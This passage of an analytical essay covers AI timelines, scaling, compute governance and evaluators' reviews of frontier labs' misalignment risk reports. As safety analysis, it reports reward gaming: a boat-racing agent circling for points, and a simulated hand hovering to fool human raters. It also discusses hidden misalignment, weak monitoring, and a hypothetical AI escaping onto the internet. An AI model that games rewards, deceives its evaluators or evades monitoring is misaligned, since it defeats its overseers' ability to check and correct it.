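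A 50 percent horizon of about three hours on real research is far below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for a model released eight months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this gap to argue against fast timelines generally. At 80 percent reliability, extrapolating METR's trend gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure inside Google (about 9 minutes). He also thinks the gap is growing.

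Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that when Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee. But agents that perform poorly today can still be improving fast. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. His figures weaken forecasts for 2027 much more than they weaken the case for expecting general AI within a decade or two.

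Figures from Anthropic led others to the opposite conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the story in "AI 2027". He uses a simple extrapolation to put recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems without needing people, less than a year away.

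In the worked example, if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain from algorithms would rise from a factor of 3 to 3² = 9, and g would rise from 15 to 45. Six orders of magnitude would then take 3.6 years instead of 5.1. If AI kept increasing the pace, they would take even less time.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A company can also speed up coding and experiments without getting faster at choosing what to try next. Models did badly at that kind of judgement in METR's November tests. Forecasters who expect full automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028 assume either that this judgement will improve as quickly as coding has, or that fast enough experiments will make it less important.

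## What earlier dates did and did not imply about risk

If general methods and more compute can produce broad systems, the narrowness argument is no longer a reason to put off thinking about the dangers of general AI. But an early date does not by itself imply danger, since a general system could arrive in 2030 and do what its owners want, or not arrive until 2090 and still be disastrous.

In 2020 someone asked on the forum LessWrong, "How would the scaling hypothesis change things?" One person who expected human-level AI between 2045 and 2060 answered that the hypothesis, if true, would bring it forward by 10 to 20 years. They said this would hardly change their low estimate of the chance of catastrophe and would be good news, because scarcity would end sooner. Another participant thought political work would become urgent if very large versions of existing networks could learn efficiently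 from little data, because a big enough project could then already transform the world.

To argue from early general AI to early danger, one needs at least three more premises:

1. Developers can't reliably make a capable system pursue the goals they intend.
2. People would not notice and correct its behaviour in time.
3. Someone runs the system with enough access to computers, money or machinery for its mistakes to do enormous harm.

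Deliberate misuse requires less, only that someone with harmful aims gets hold of a powerful system that obeys them. The scaling hypothesis implies none of these premises.

Narrow systems had already provided some evidence about goals. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and listed five research problems, including side effects and exploiting a flawed reward. The CoastRunners program could do little harm because it controlled only a boat in a game.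 Breadth does not cause such accidents, but it increases the harm they can do.

Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. That may be true, but a program can understand what people want without aiming at it. Training on points reinforces whatever behavior earns points, so a cleverer program in the boat-racing game would have been quicker to find the lagoon where it could keep scoring without finishing the race.

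### Safety research on existing methods

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a practical conclusion from scaling in "Prosaic AI Alignment" (November 2016), before most people had heard of scaling. He defined prosaic AGI as AI that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and gave it a better than 10 percent chance. His main reason resembled the lesson that Sutton drew in 2019 from AI's history.

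Christiano thought nobody would know how to align such a system (make it pursue what people want). He imagined an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its computers. People could agree to run only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

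If prosaic AGI is possible, researchers can start work on existing systems. This is a direct answer to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details of future AI. If the most likely version of some detail has probability p, they can assume that version and be right with probability p, so knowing the detail in advance would make their work at most

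1/p

times as productive. For p = 0.25, the gain is at most fourfold.

He guessed that an hour of alignment work might matter ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it comes later. If the chance of early arrival is only 10 percent, the early case contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected value of the hour, and the later case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On these numbers, a person who thinks general AI is probably far off should still do about half of their alignment work as if it were near.

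Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind soon had a result. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), they showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second network to give each clip a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The program then learned to earn high scores. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, and people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original model with 175 billion. It also helped make ChatGPT usable.

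So useful early work was possible, contrary to what Ng supposed. But the 2017 experiments also exposed a weakness of the method. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the people judging the clips rewarded it because it looked as if it was grasping the ball. That problem should get worse as systems take on work that people can't easily check.

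A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* raised a different doubt by imagining a safety organisation founded in 2010 to work on scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. Much of its work would probably have been of no use, because deep learning replaced those designs, and by 2015 the organisation might have been a laughingstock. But its early results could have attracted talent and money that it could then have moved to deep learning. A bet on current methods succeeds only if they last. Christiano's bet did succeed, as the language models of 2026 still use transformers, pretraining and reinforcement learning.

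Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that impossibility is hard to establish, and that if they are right, people need to know early, because their only option would be to agree not to build such systems.

Scaling also affected what goals researchers expected a trained system to have. Shah argued in a comment on the Alignment Newsletter that the text a model learns from shapes it much more than the training objective does, since choosing an objective takes perhaps tens of bits of information and the data contain millions. A future GPT might therefore not be "trying" to predict the next word, and would probably not manipulate people to make their writing more predictable. Another reader objected that some objectives might still make a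 safe model far more likely, and Shah agreed that his argument did not rule this out. The argument is also less reassuring now that developers follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, a method that has produced systems that exploit their rewards, such as the CoastRunners program.

### Could spending jump?

GPT-3 made some people worry about how suddenly danger might come, as well as how soon. Andy Jones (2020), in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, described an overhang as a period in which people could build transformative AI but haven't realised it, so AI ability jumps once someone does.

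Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger within months, and based this worry on a comparison of budgets. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million, so a run 100 times larger would cost about $500 million, or less if prices fell. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment.

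The post also listed possible obstacles. GPT-3's processors amounted to about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a project 100 times as large would have needed a whole quarter's supply. Connecting 500,000 processors would also be much harder than connecting 500.

The jump did not happen. Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and said the mistake was assuming that executives would react to GPT-3 as strongly as Jones had. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 65 times as much as GPT-3. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would take 2.6 years, close to the 2.8 years between the two releases. Jones was right that companies would find the money, but their spending followed a steep trend instead of jumping.

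Some people argued the opposite, that earlier AI could be safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that short timelines with a slow takeoff seemed the safest combination, partly because less unused computing power would be available for a sudden jump. This would make sense if the supply of chips grew at the same rate whatever AI companies did. But progress in AI has led companies to build chip factories, data centres and power plants, so developing AI sooner also increased the computing power available for the next step.

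*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* makes a related case for optimism. It accepts that OpenAI's scaling results could start an arms race, but suggests that money spent on transformers might otherwise have gone into approaches more likely to produce dangerous AI, such as copying the brain's neocortex. Nobody can check where that money would have gone. Spending on AI has also grown so much since 2020 that most of it probably would not otherwise have been spent on AI.

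An overhang can also exist without money being involved, when a model has an ability that nobody has brought out. OpenAI, for example, tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. A safety test can miss abilities in the same way.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Brooks's other reassurance was that people would encounter weaker, merely annoying machines first and adjust. This depends on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually, which Gwern and Christiano debated on LessWrong in November 2021.

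Christiano had said that GPT-3 fitted his picture of steady progress much better than Yudkowsky's picture of more abrupt progress. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, supported him with a graph of results on the Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend on that test.

Gwern replied that nobody cares about the Penn Treebank. He wrote that a model scoring 0.95 bits per character might be a toy and one scoring 0.80 might be useful, but nobody could have predicted this from the graph. In a conversation he made up, someone asks a forecaster at what score a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, and the forecaster can't answer but offers to project future scores.

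He suspected that the smooth curve was an average of hundreds or thousands of sudden improvements. Suppose each skill a model learns lowers its average loss by 0.0005 bits, and each doubling of compute adds 20 skills. The loss then falls steadily by 0.01 bits per doubling, even though the model acquires each skill suddenly. No one can tell from the line whether the next 20 skills will include a harmless one, such as writing better limericks, or a dangerous one, such as breaking into a bank.

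Christiano answered that the main lesson of GPT-3 was that trends had continued when pessimists had expected them to break, and that researchers extrapolate scores on useful tasks as well as loss. He was willing to make predictions about benchmarks or the money AI earns. If those were the wrong measures, he said, his critics should propose better ones. Barnett added that Google had found a nearly linear relationship between a chatbot's prediction score and how sensible and specific people judged its answers to be.

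Both had a point. Christiano's position is easier to test, and anyone who expects sudden jumps but can't name one in advance is hard to prove wrong. But a trend in a measurable ability is reassuring only if the dangerous ability follows the same trend, and later work found predictable trends on only a minority of tasks.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their numerical forecasts differed. Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Models reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this at least doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, which is useful evidence but far from decisive. There had also been a warning in 2024, when a DeepMind system came within one point of gold, although it took up to three days on some problems.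 On this evidence, progress was faster than Christiano expected but not completely abrupt. People who were paying attention had a year's notice, which is little time to pass a law or redesign a safety test.

### Compute as something to regulate

Dependence on compute also has an advantage, because governments can control large amounts of hardware more easily than ideas. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (February 2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons: large data centres are hard to hide, governments can deny people chips, officials can count chips and calculations, and very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. If general AI had depended on one clever algorithm instead, a small team might have built it unnoticed.

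The European Union's AI Act uses this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has to assess the risks and report serious incidents.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with

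10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is barely more than GPT-3 took. Training compute also leaves out what a model does with more time to think. The threshold still catches whoever reaches a new level of ability first, since that normally takes one of the largest runs. It therefore gives governments some time to see what a new kind of model can do before many others can build one, but it can't keep the ability scarce for long.

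High costs limit the number of developers but put more pressure on each to recover its investment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, including that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as strict biological safeguards. Christiano described this incentive problem in 2016, and making compute visible helps only if somebody is willing to enforce a limit.

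### Ability is not the same as power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may improve quickly but still expect its effects to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they divide the rise of a technology into three stages. Invention, the only stage that scaling laws describe, produces a new language model. Innovation turns the model into a product such as a legal research tool, and diffusion is the slow process by which law firms adopt it.

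In Narayanan's slides, the bar exam illustrates the gap between a model and a product. A model can pass the exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A firm that uses the model also has to find out when it invents cases, decide who is liable and reorganise its work. In medicine or aviation, regulators slow adoption further.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which is the ability to change the world. They argue that people became powerful more through tools and institutions than through raw intelligence, and that people can decide how much power to give AI. Their methods of control come from ordinary engineering and include audits, automatic shutdowns and limiting each program to the access it needs. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build AI, because restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure.

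This is a serious objection to the premise about deployment, and it does not depend on AI staying narrow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. The reply is fair, because AI could spread gradually and people could still be unable to control it. An electric motor also can't find a way round a safety switch, whereas even a simple learning system can find behaviour its designers did not foresee, as the CoastRunners program did.

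Slow diffusion also offers the least protection inside AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new model, but the model's developer can use it within a week to help build the next one, giving it access to valuable code and a lot of computing power. If AI speeds up AI research, AI capabilities could grow quickly while most of the economy has hardly changed.

### How developers and evaluators judge the risk now

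Recent risk assessments therefore concentrate on AI companies' own use of their systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, it examined means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether anyone would stop them). A simplified formula for the chance of a catastrophe is

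P = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if it tries).

The case for general methods and compute mostly concerns the first factor. With invented values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 for the three factors, the product is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If models become fully able, so that the first factor rises to 1, and nothing else changes, the product rises to 0.03, a hundred times as high.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately for several such claims, including that its models are unlikely to hide strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misaligned behaviour. The report rates the overall risk from misalignment as low. It also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which Gwern worried about in 2021.

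In October, three METR researchers examined that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

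The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR was relying on the formula's first factor being small. That is a good reason to think the models of July 2026 were not catastrophic, but it gives little reassurance about their successors, because developers are working to raise that factor. A safety case that rests on motive or opportunity could last longer.

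METR's other reviews suggest that the margin is shrinking. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from AI that automates AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Evaluators who judge the risk to be low because models' abilities are limited may therefore find it harder to tell when those abilities are no longer limited enough.
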